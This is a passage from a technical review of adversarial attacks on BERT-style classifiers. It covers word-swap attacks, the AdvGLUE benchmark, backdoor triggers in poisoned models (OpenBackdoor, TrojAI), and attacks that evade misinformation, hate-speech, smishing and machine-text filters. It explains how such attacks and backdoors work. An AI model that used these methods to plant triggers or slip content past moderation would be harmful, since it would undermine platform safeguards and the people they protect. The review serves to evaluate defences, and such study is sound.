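SAFER and RanMASK both classify many randomly altered copies of a text, and their accuracy under attack depends on how they combine the results. Suppose the model classifies all 100 copies of a review as positive. A vote returns 100% for "positive", even after a word swap that slightly lowers the model's confidence on every copy. Because the score doesn't change, TextFooler moves on to another word. On AG News under TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy was 78.6% when it used voting and 31.8% when it averaged the copies' scores. Accuracy without an attack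 was 94.3% with either method.

The underlying classifier is the same, so the extra 47 points come from hiding scores from an attack that relies on them. The researchers therefore used averaging in the main comparison. A service could still use voting, but attacks that use only the label would not need the scores.

### AdvGLUE: one set of examples for every model

Attacking each model afresh takes hundreds of queries per text, so collecting altered texts once and testing every model on them takes less computation. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this for five GLUE tasks, including SST-2. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, draws on 14 methods: word swaps, misspellings, paraphrases, irrelevant additions such as a random web address, and examples written by people.

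They ran the automatic attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, then filtered the results:

1. An example built to fool one of the three had to fool the other two as well.
2. Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, the researchers kept the versions most similar to the originals.
3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original one.

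These filters removed about 90% of the successful attacks. On SST-2, they cut TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0%. The full test set, including examples that needed no filtering, has 4,978 items.

According to the abstract, around 90% of the attacks changed the meaning or misled the human annotators. The paper's breakdown doesn't support this figure. The automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before any worker saw them, often because an example failed to fool a second model, which has nothing to do with its meaning. Of the rest, 30% to 40% were rejected because the workers didn't agree, and 20% to 30% because they chose a new label. At the midpoints of these ranges, the workers rejected about 60% of the examples they saw.

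Even the 60% partly reflects a strict rule that at least four of five workers must choose the expected label. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people chose the expected label for 72% of rewritten texts. If five workers each chose it independently at that rate, at least four would do so for only 57% of texts.

| Model | AdvGLUE, SST-2 part | AdvGLUE, average | Ordinary GLUE, average |
|---|---|---|---|
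| BERT-large | 33.0 | 33.7 | 85.8 |
| BERT-large with SMART | 25.2 | 30.3 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.5 | 50.2 | 91.4 |
| RoBERTa-large with SMART | 50.9 | 53.7 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa-large with FreeLB | 61.7 | 50.5 | 92.3 |
| RoBERTa-large with InfoBERT | 47.6 | 46.0 | 89.1 |
| ELECTRA-large | 58.6 | 41.7 | 93.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 57.9 | 60.9 | 92.7 |

Adversarial training helps much less on this benchmark than in its designers' tests. SMART raises RoBERTa's average by 3.5 points but lowers BERT's by 3.4. FreeLB leaves RoBERTa's average almost unchanged, but only because a 17-point gain on RTE offsets a 19-point loss on one of the two MNLI test sets. Even the adaptive PGD that Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested in 2025 left BERT-base below 50% on the SST-2 part.

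A score below 50% on a two-label task is partly a result of how Wang and colleagues chose the examples. They included most of them because they fooled a BERT model that differs from the one in the table mainly in its random starting point. They did not use DeBERTa to select examples, which explains part of its lead over BERT. Wang and colleagues argue that the examples expose weaknesses common to many models, since ELECTRA's average score is lower than RoBERTa's. However, most of that gap comes from MNLI and RTE, and the two models are level on SST-2.

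AdvGLUE's examples also stay the same whatever defence they face. If a developer puts a new spelling corrector in front of BERT and it repairs most of the benchmark's misspellings, the score rises, but an attacker who knows about the corrector would search for misspellings that it misses. The test set is private, which prevents developers from training on it but doesn't solve this problem. *Searching for an Effective Defender* uses fresh attacks, which choose new words for each defended model. However, these attacks follow the same procedure every time, and voting defeats that procedure without making the classifier much better.

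### Encoders and language models

ModernBERT appeared three years after AdvGLUE. Its higher score on ordinary GLUE is weak evidence that it is more robust, because ELECTRA has the highest ordinary GLUE score in the table but a lower AdvGLUE average than every version of RoBERTa.

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report a dramatic difference between models. TextFooler succeeded against BERT 93.75% of the time, while attacks on RoBERTa and on Flan-T5, a small language model that follows instructions, never succeeded. The experiments are too small and too different to support this ranking:

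| Model | Attack | Dataset named in the methods | Accuracy before attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TextFooler | SST-2 | 48% of 100 inputs | 45 of 48 |
| RoBERTa | BERT-Attack | SQuAD v2, question answering | 35% of 20 inputs | 0 of 7 |
| Flan-T5 | TextFooler | SST-2 and SQuAD v2 | 35% | 0 |

RoBERTa faced a different attack from the one in BERT's headline result, and apparently a different task. The task is uncertain because the inputs average fewer than nine words, far shorter than the encyclopedia passages in SQuAD. The paper's summary also gives RoBERTa's original accuracy as 20% instead of 35%. With only seven attempts, an attack that normally works a third of the time would fail every time in about one test in 17.

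The accuracies before the attack are a more basic problem. Fine-tuned BERT usually exceeds 90% on SST-2, so a model at 48% has probably not learned the task. An untrained output layer may give the labels nearly equal probabilities, so that a small edit easily changes the prediction, or it may give every input the same label regardless of edits. Either could explain these results even if the models were equally robust. RoBERTa is not immune to word swaps, as tests by Mozes and colleagues showed.

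Valdes Gonzalez compares encoders with prompted language models, using properly trained models but testing them only on ordinary text. A fair robustness test would run a new attack against each model on the same texts. On IMDB, TextFooler used an average of 488 queries per review against undefended BERT, or 488,000 for 1,000 reviews. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez reports for long reviews, that many queries would cost about $12 with BERT and between $410 and $1,030 with the prompted models. These costs are modest for a research group, but a language model that returns only a label would need a different attack.

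### OpenBackdoor and CUBE

A fair comparison involving planted triggers must also hold constant what the attacker releases. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) distinguish three cases and criticise earlier papers for mixing them up. An attacker who releases a poisoned dataset can't control the training, and users can inspect the texts, so tests should vary the poisoning rate and include poisoned examples with correct labels. If the attacker releases a poisoned general-purpose model, researchers should test it on several tasks after fine-tuning it on clean data. If the attacker releases a model already trained for one task, researchers should test it both as released and after further fine-tuning on clean data.

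Their toolkit, OpenBackdoor, contains 12 attacks and five defences. It also measures how much a trigger disturbs the text, which success rates leave out. These are the averages for SST-2:

| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Similarity to the original, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +413 | 93.0 |
| Sentence | −142 | 83.8 |
| Syntax | −167 | 66.5 |
| Style | +228 | 59.4 |

Adding a whole sentence or changing the syntax makes the text more predictable to a language model, which helps explain why ONION misses these triggers. The similarity scores come from the same encoder used in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, which sets a minimum score of 0.84. Only the rare-word trigger would meet that minimum on average.

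Cui and colleagues warn that some labels may change because the text's meaning has changed rather than because of the trigger. This effect seems small for syntax triggers, judging by the clean-training results of Jin, Wang and Shang. Cui and colleagues also found that success rates depend heavily on the length of the test texts and the size of the fine-tuning dataset, so earlier papers may have overestimated how effective the attacks are.

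Cui and colleagues found few defences for developers who train on a poisoned dataset, so they added their own, CUBE. It groups the training texts by the features a model computes for them and removes the groups that appear poisoned. Developers don't have to guess whether the trigger is a word or a sentence pattern, but CUBE works only if poisoned texts form separate groups. Cui and colleagues report that it removes poisoned texts effectively.

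*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) presents a rival method and reports much worse results for CUBE on Vicuna-7B, a generative model. On a question-answering dataset, CUBE marked many clean texts as poisoned. The groups it formed had negative silhouette scores, meaning that texts tended to lie closer to another group than to their own. CUBE may therefore not work on every model, but these results aren't evidence that it fails on a BERT classifier.

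### TrojAI: finding the poisoned model

A developer who downloads a model may have neither its training data nor a text that contains the trigger. The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran with NIST, tested whether detectors could recognise poisoned models under those conditions. Teams submitted detectors to a server, which ran them on models the teams could not see.

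NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022* describes the last of the language rounds from 2021 and 2022. The models in that round were versions of RoBERTa, DistilBERT and a small ELECTRA, trained to classify sentiment, recognise names or answer questions. Teams received 210 models for practice, and the hidden test set had just over 400. Half of the practice models were poisoned, according to NIST's *Round 9 Train Dataset*.

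NIST used more varied triggers than "cf", including the ordinary word "standard" and the phrase "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany". Some worked only in one half of the text, or only on texts with a particular label. NIST also put harmless phrases of the same kind into the data for clean models, so that a detector could not identify a poisoned model from an odd phrase alone. Each detector had 15 minutes per model.

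Most of the successful language detectors used trigger inversion, a search for a short phrase that makes the model produce one particular answer. If the search finds an unusually effective phrase, the detector flags the model as poisoned. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the two teams that used this method in all five rounds. AUC measures how well a detector's scores separate poisoned models from clean ones. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and a detector that always output 50% would score 0.69.

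| Round | Purdue, AUC | Purdue, cross-entropy | Indiana, AUC | Indiana, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Names, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| All three tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The Purdue results are impressive because the team could not choose the test models. Indiana's detector ranked the models fairly well in April 2021, but its probabilities were less accurate than answering 50% for every model, so it must have given the wrong answer a high probability for some of them.

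A detector with an AUC of 0.92 still makes many errors. If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 76% of poisoned models when set to flag 10% of clean ones. If one downloaded model in 100 were poisoned, only 7% of the models it flagged would be poisoned.

Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural Trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts from their data, much as SNLI models learned to treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. This may explain some false alarms, since a search for a planted trigger could find such a phrase in a clean model. Reese and colleagues also warn that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and struggles when several triggers lead to the same label. Removing a trigger completely from a poisoned model without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

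The hidden models also resembled the practice ones, because NIST generated both by the same process. The January 2022 round included poisoned sentiment models only if they scored above 0.9 on texts with the trigger, so it left out weakly planted triggers. A defender facing a real attacker would not have 210 practice models or any assurance that the trigger works well. NIST cautions that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset in question, and in tests on TrojAI's image models, several detectors that did well in the round they were built for did poorly on models from other rounds.

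## Tests in misinformation, fraud and other fields of use

Claims that attacks on text classifiers work "in practice" are usually based on laboratory tests, in which researchers train a classifier on a realistic task and then attack it. Tests of commercial systems are much rarer. Public records of how real users try to get past a filter are rarer still, because the companies that hold this data publish very little.

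*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of how changing one word could get a message past a misinformation filter. The filter blocks "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!", so the sender changes "approaching" to "coming" and the message gets through. A misinformation campaign in Poland in 2020 spread messages much like this one.

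### BODEGA

Their benchmark, BODEGA, has four tasks, each with two labels and about 400 texts to attack:

- Hyperpartisan news: whole articles, labelled by the political bias of the source.
- Propaganda: single sentences from newspaper articles, labelled by whether they use a propaganda technique.
- Fact-checking: a claim together with passages from Wikipedia that support or refute it.
- Rumours: Twitter threads, labelled by whether the first post contains a rumour. The classifier trains on threads about several news events and faces attacks on threads about a different one.

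The attacker sees the classifier's score, knows what type of model it is, has its training data and can send unlimited queries. Each rewrite then gets a score:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

The benchmark scores each attack by multiplying confusion, semantic similarity and character similarity. Confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how closely two sentences match in meaning. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of characters edited to the length of the longer text. If changing five characters in a 100-character post flips the label, and the BLEURT score is 0.80, the attack scores 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The benchmark averages these scores over all the texts, counting failures as zero.

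With this score, nobody has to choose a minimum similarity in advance. A paraphrasing attack called SCPN changed the label of 82% of the news articles but scored 0.00, because its paraphrases barely resembled the originals.

Averaged over four classifiers, BERT-Attack changed the label of 90% of news articles, 83% of fact-checking texts, 72% of propaganda sentences and 62% of rumour threads. These percentages include every change of label, even those that corrected a classifier's mistake. This matters most for propaganda, where BERT's F1 was only 0.64 before the attack.

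A second test attacked only misinformation that the classifier had caught, which is closer to what a real attacker wants. Przybyła and colleagues emphasise that Gemma, a generative language model, can be easier to attack than BERT. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 0.52 against the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma and 0.41 against BERT. But on news articles it scored 0.31 against Gemma and 0.57 against BERT, so neither model was safer on both tasks.

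The researchers also read 80 of the highest-scoring rewrites, all made by BERT-Attack against a small recurrent network (BiLSTM). In 14, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. One rewrite changed a film's date from 1986 to 1987 in the claim but not in the evidence. This made a true claim false, so the classifier was right to change its answer. Rewrites with lower scores probably preserve meaning less well.

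### BeamAttack

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, used BODEGA to test a more thorough search. It works as follows:

1. It ranks the words by importance. One way is to mask each word in turn, as BERT-Attack does. The other is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on many altered copies of the text.
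2. For the most important word, a RoBERTa language model proposes replacements that fit the context. The attack can also delete the word or leave it alone.
3. It runs the classifier on every version and keeps the k versions that lower the correct label's score most.
4. It repeats this for the next word, starting from all k versions, until it has enough successful rewrites. It returns the one that BLEURT rates closest to the original.

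The main difference from TextFooler is that this search keeps several versions of the text. As an invented example, suppose one replacement lowers the correct label's probability to 0.70 and another lowers it to 0.75. TextFooler would continue only from the first. If replacing the next word can lower the probability to 0.55 in the first version and 0.45 in the second, only a search that kept both would change the label.

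The table shows the share of texts whose label BeamAttack changed and the average number of queries. The RoBERTa classifier was adversarially trained. The COVID-19 task, which consists of social media posts, was added to the benchmark later.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa | Queries, BERT | Queries, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4,328 | 4,597 |
| Propaganda | 97% | 98% | 97% | 1,373 | 10,287 |
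| Fact-checking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,391 | 499 |
| Rumours | 100% | 80% | 87% | 10,619 | 15,458 |
| COVID-19 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 2,629 | 6,491 |

The abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but the average over these results is 97%. Adversarial training may have helped against a weaker search. On propaganda, BERT-Attack succeeded 70% of the time against BERT but only 32% against the adversarially trained RoBERTa. BeamAttack still fooled RoBERTa, but it needed more queries than for BERT, over 10,000 per sentence, and its rewrites were further from the original meaning, with an average semantic similarity of 0.55 compared with 0.77 for BERT.

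Fazla and colleagues' counts imply that about 36% of successful rewrites change only one word, although they write that most do. They analyse 2,130 single-word rewrites, which they say are 90.48% of all the single-word ones, so the total is about 2,354 out of 6,503 successes. One may still be the most common number of words changed.

The success rates also look much less impressive given the human ratings. Fazla and colleagues first built their attack for a 2024 competition, which a rival team describes in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024). The aim was to change the classifier's decision while preserving the text's meaning. Human raters judged that only 7% of the BeamAttack rewrites they saw preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. One rewrite changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

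All the rated texts came from fact-checking, and 96% were attacks on RoBERTa. The published results for that combination show a 100% success rate and an average semantic similarity of 0.84, so the automatic score did not reflect most of the damage to meaning. Meaning is probably hardest to preserve in fact-checking, since one word can decide whether a claim is true, while a news article with one garbled sentence may still convey its main point.

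### Fifty attempts instead of thousands

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) estimates that social media platforms allow a user between 10 and 100 submissions a day, and it limits each attack to 50 queries per text.

They also built an attack for these conditions, TREPAT, which splits the text into fragments and asks a language model to rephrase each one. The full version then breaks each rephrasing into separate changes. If the model turns "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into a sentence about a "surge in" prices that "has caused" unease, TREPAT can try each change alone or combine several. A simpler version submits the whole rephrasing.

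| Attack on BERT, 50 queries | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 34.6% | 30.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| BeamAttack, reduced settings | 24.0% | 10.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| TREPAT, whole rephrasings | 56.3% | 64.4% | 17.1% | 30.0% |
| TREPAT, separate changes | 38.7% | 44.4% | 14.2% | 18.5% |

BeamAttack succeeded on 80% to 100% of texts without a query limit, but on only 0% to 24% with one. The researchers acknowledge that they only reduced its settings and that someone could probably adapt it better. BERT-Attack tests the importance of each word before it replaces any. The news articles average 709 words, so it runs out of queries before making a replacement and fails on all of them.

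TREPAT's results are more worrying for a platform. Using a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, TREPAT changed BERT's label on more than half of the propaganda and fact-checking texts. Two linguists compared its rewrites with those of the best older attack and judged that TREPAT's preserved meaning better in 64% to 75% of the cases where they had a preference. This comparison doesn't show for how many rewrites the original label would still be correct.

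The test is still easier than a real attack in one respect, because TREPAT receives the classifier's numerical score, while a user normally learns only whether the post was published. Przybyła and colleagues kept this assumption so that nobody could use their tool directly against a platform. But a campaign with many accounts could make more than 50 attempts.

### Hate speech

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) collect results from earlier studies in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*. In a 2024 study, invisible and look-alike characters reduced the accuracy of a hate-speech classifier based on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, from 91.8% to 13.1%. In a 2023 study, 90.7% of the texts produced by a prompted language model evaded HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language.

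One defence uses a language model to reword each post several times, runs a group of classifiers on all the rewordings and combines their predictions. If an odd spelling in the original post fools the classifiers, their predictions on the rewordings should correct the error. The paper proposing this defence reports better accuracy under attack on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts.

The defence depends on the rewordings keeping the original meaning, which may be hardest with hateful text. In the TREPAT experiments, language models often replaced crude or toxic wording with euphemisms. If a model softens an insult in every rewording, the classifiers' votes on the rewordings may outnumber their votes on the plainly hateful original.

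### Fraudulent text messages

Smishing is phishing by text message, such as a fake bank alert that asks for a PIN. In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026) tested five classifiers on English and Swahili messages, with mobile money users in mind. Two were multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The others were Random Forest and XGBoost, which are collections of decision trees that rely on word counts, and a small neural network.

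The researchers measure the damage with a degradation ratio:

RDR = (F1 on clean text − F1 under attack) / F1 on clean text

A ratio of 0 means no loss and 1 means total failure. For mBERT, look-alike letters, invisible characters and misspellings reduced F1 from 0.943 to 0.800, so the ratio is 0.143 / 0.943, or 0.15. These are the ratios at the highest intensity:

| Classifier | Clean F1 | Altered characters | Altered spacing | Switched language |
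|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 0.941 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| XGBoost | 0.895 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Small neural network | 0.897 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| mBERT | 0.943 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.957 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Replacing one letter with a look-alike makes a word unrecognisable to a word-count model, while the encoders still receive some recognisable fragments. Extra or missing spaces reduce the encoders' performance more, probably because they change how the tokeniser splits several words at once. Translating the key words has little effect, since both encoders learned to give similar vectors to words with the same meaning in different languages.

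The five models in the table were not all tested with the same attacks. Chiuseni and colleagues used general edits against the older models, but against the encoders they edited only the three to ten tokens that received the most attention. They also tried the general edits on the encoders, and the ratio stayed below 0.03. The encoders' advantage therefore looks even larger when the attacks are the same.

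However, 0.35 isn't necessarily the worst an attacker could do. The attack picks important tokens but, unlike the misspelling attack by Pruthi and colleagues, doesn't search for the most harmful edit. High attention on a token also doesn't prove that the answer depends on it, as the researchers acknowledge.

The test set contains only about 71 fraudulent messages. If neither encoder raised any false alarms, the gap between mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa under altered characters would be about six messages. The researchers use this gap to argue that accuracy on clean text doesn't predict robustness, but it is weak evidence, especially as the two encoders have the best clean scores and the lowest ratios in almost every test. The altered messages may also differ from what fraudsters send, because Gemini, a language model, wrote them.

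### Machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text must have a very low false positive rate, because a mistake could mean wrongly accusing a student of cheating. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) therefore set their detectors to flag 1% of human texts and measured how many machine-written texts the detectors caught. The texts were news stories by people and by 13 language models, the newest from early 2024.

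Ordinary ModernBERT detected 94.3% of unaltered machine-written texts, more than any of the six other encoders tested. It was then trained on altered texts as well. A second version, PIFE, first converts each text to a standard form, measures how much this changes it, and gives the classifier those measurements along with the text.

| Alteration | ModernBERT with adversarial training | ModernBERT with PIFE |
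|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Deleted characters | 84.3% | 97.6% |
| Keyboard typos | 70.0% | 94.8% |
| Synonyms | 69.6% | 91.5% |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 85.4% |
| Look-alike characters | 43.5% | 92.1% |

Teja and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against simple noise but fails when the wording changes. Their results only partly support this. The detector missed about half of the paraphrased texts, but look-alike characters, which are also simple noise, did more harm than paraphrasing. The paper also has no results for ordinary ModernBERT under these attacks, so it is unclear how much the adversarial training helped.

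PIFE did much better, but this may be partly because it treats any sign of editing as evidence that a machine wrote the text. The adversarial training is described as adding altered machine-written texts but no altered human ones. If PIFE learned from similar data, it could flag text by people who make many typos or paste text with odd characters from a website. Treating edits as evidence of machine writing might also explain why the detector with adversarial training caught more texts with invisible characters than ordinary ModernBERT caught when the texts were unaltered.

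The test set has only about 109 human texts, so a 1% false positive rate means misclassifying just one of them. One unusual human article could shift the threshold and change every figure in the table. PIFE has also not been tested against an attacker who knows about it and chooses edits that its conversion to a standard form leaves unchanged.

### Commercial systems

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion point out that attacking live platforms for research would be illegal in most countries, would break the services' terms and could spread more misinformation if the attack worked.

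Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues tested commercial systems in *Bad Characters* (2022), using edits that a reader can't see, such as invisible characters and look-alike letters. They report that these edits worked against products from companies including Microsoft and Google. The systems ranged from machine translation to web search, so the result concerns how software handles text in general rather than BERT classifiers in particular.

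A test of a company's live service covers the whole system, including any cleaning of the text before it reaches the model, which laboratory tests usually leave out. But outsiders rarely know which model a service uses, and the company can change it at any time. A result from 2022 is therefore weak evidence about the same product today.

The 2025 results for the ModernBERT detector suggest that newer encoders still have this weakness. A company could remove much of it by first converting look-alike characters to ordinary letters. Chiuseni and colleagues recommend that step but didn't test it.

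### Edits by real users

In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of altered spellings from online text and used them to attack BERT and RoBERTa. Using spellings that people had actually written answers the complaint that researchers invent edits nobody would make. But the attack was still a laboratory test, and it doesn't show whether any filter let these spellings through or why people used them. They may have been jokes, habits or attempts to avoid a filter.

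The best evidence would be a platform's records of posts that its classifier blocked and users then edited and reposted. Outside researchers can't normally get these records. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion say that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, but that European regulation may change this.

The same problem makes it hard to know whether anyone has used a universal or planted trigger against a deployed BERT classifier. The trigger experiments, including DARCY's test on a fake-news detector, used models that the researchers controlled, so they can't show whether this has happened.

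A lack of public cases would not show that trigger attacks are rare. A successful attack produces a wrong label that looks like an ordinary error, so the operator may never investigate it, and a company that finds an attack has little reason to publish it. Attackers may also seldom use triggers, because rewording a message or opening another account is easier than poisoning a training set. Outsiders cannot reliably estimate how common these attacks are without the companies' records.
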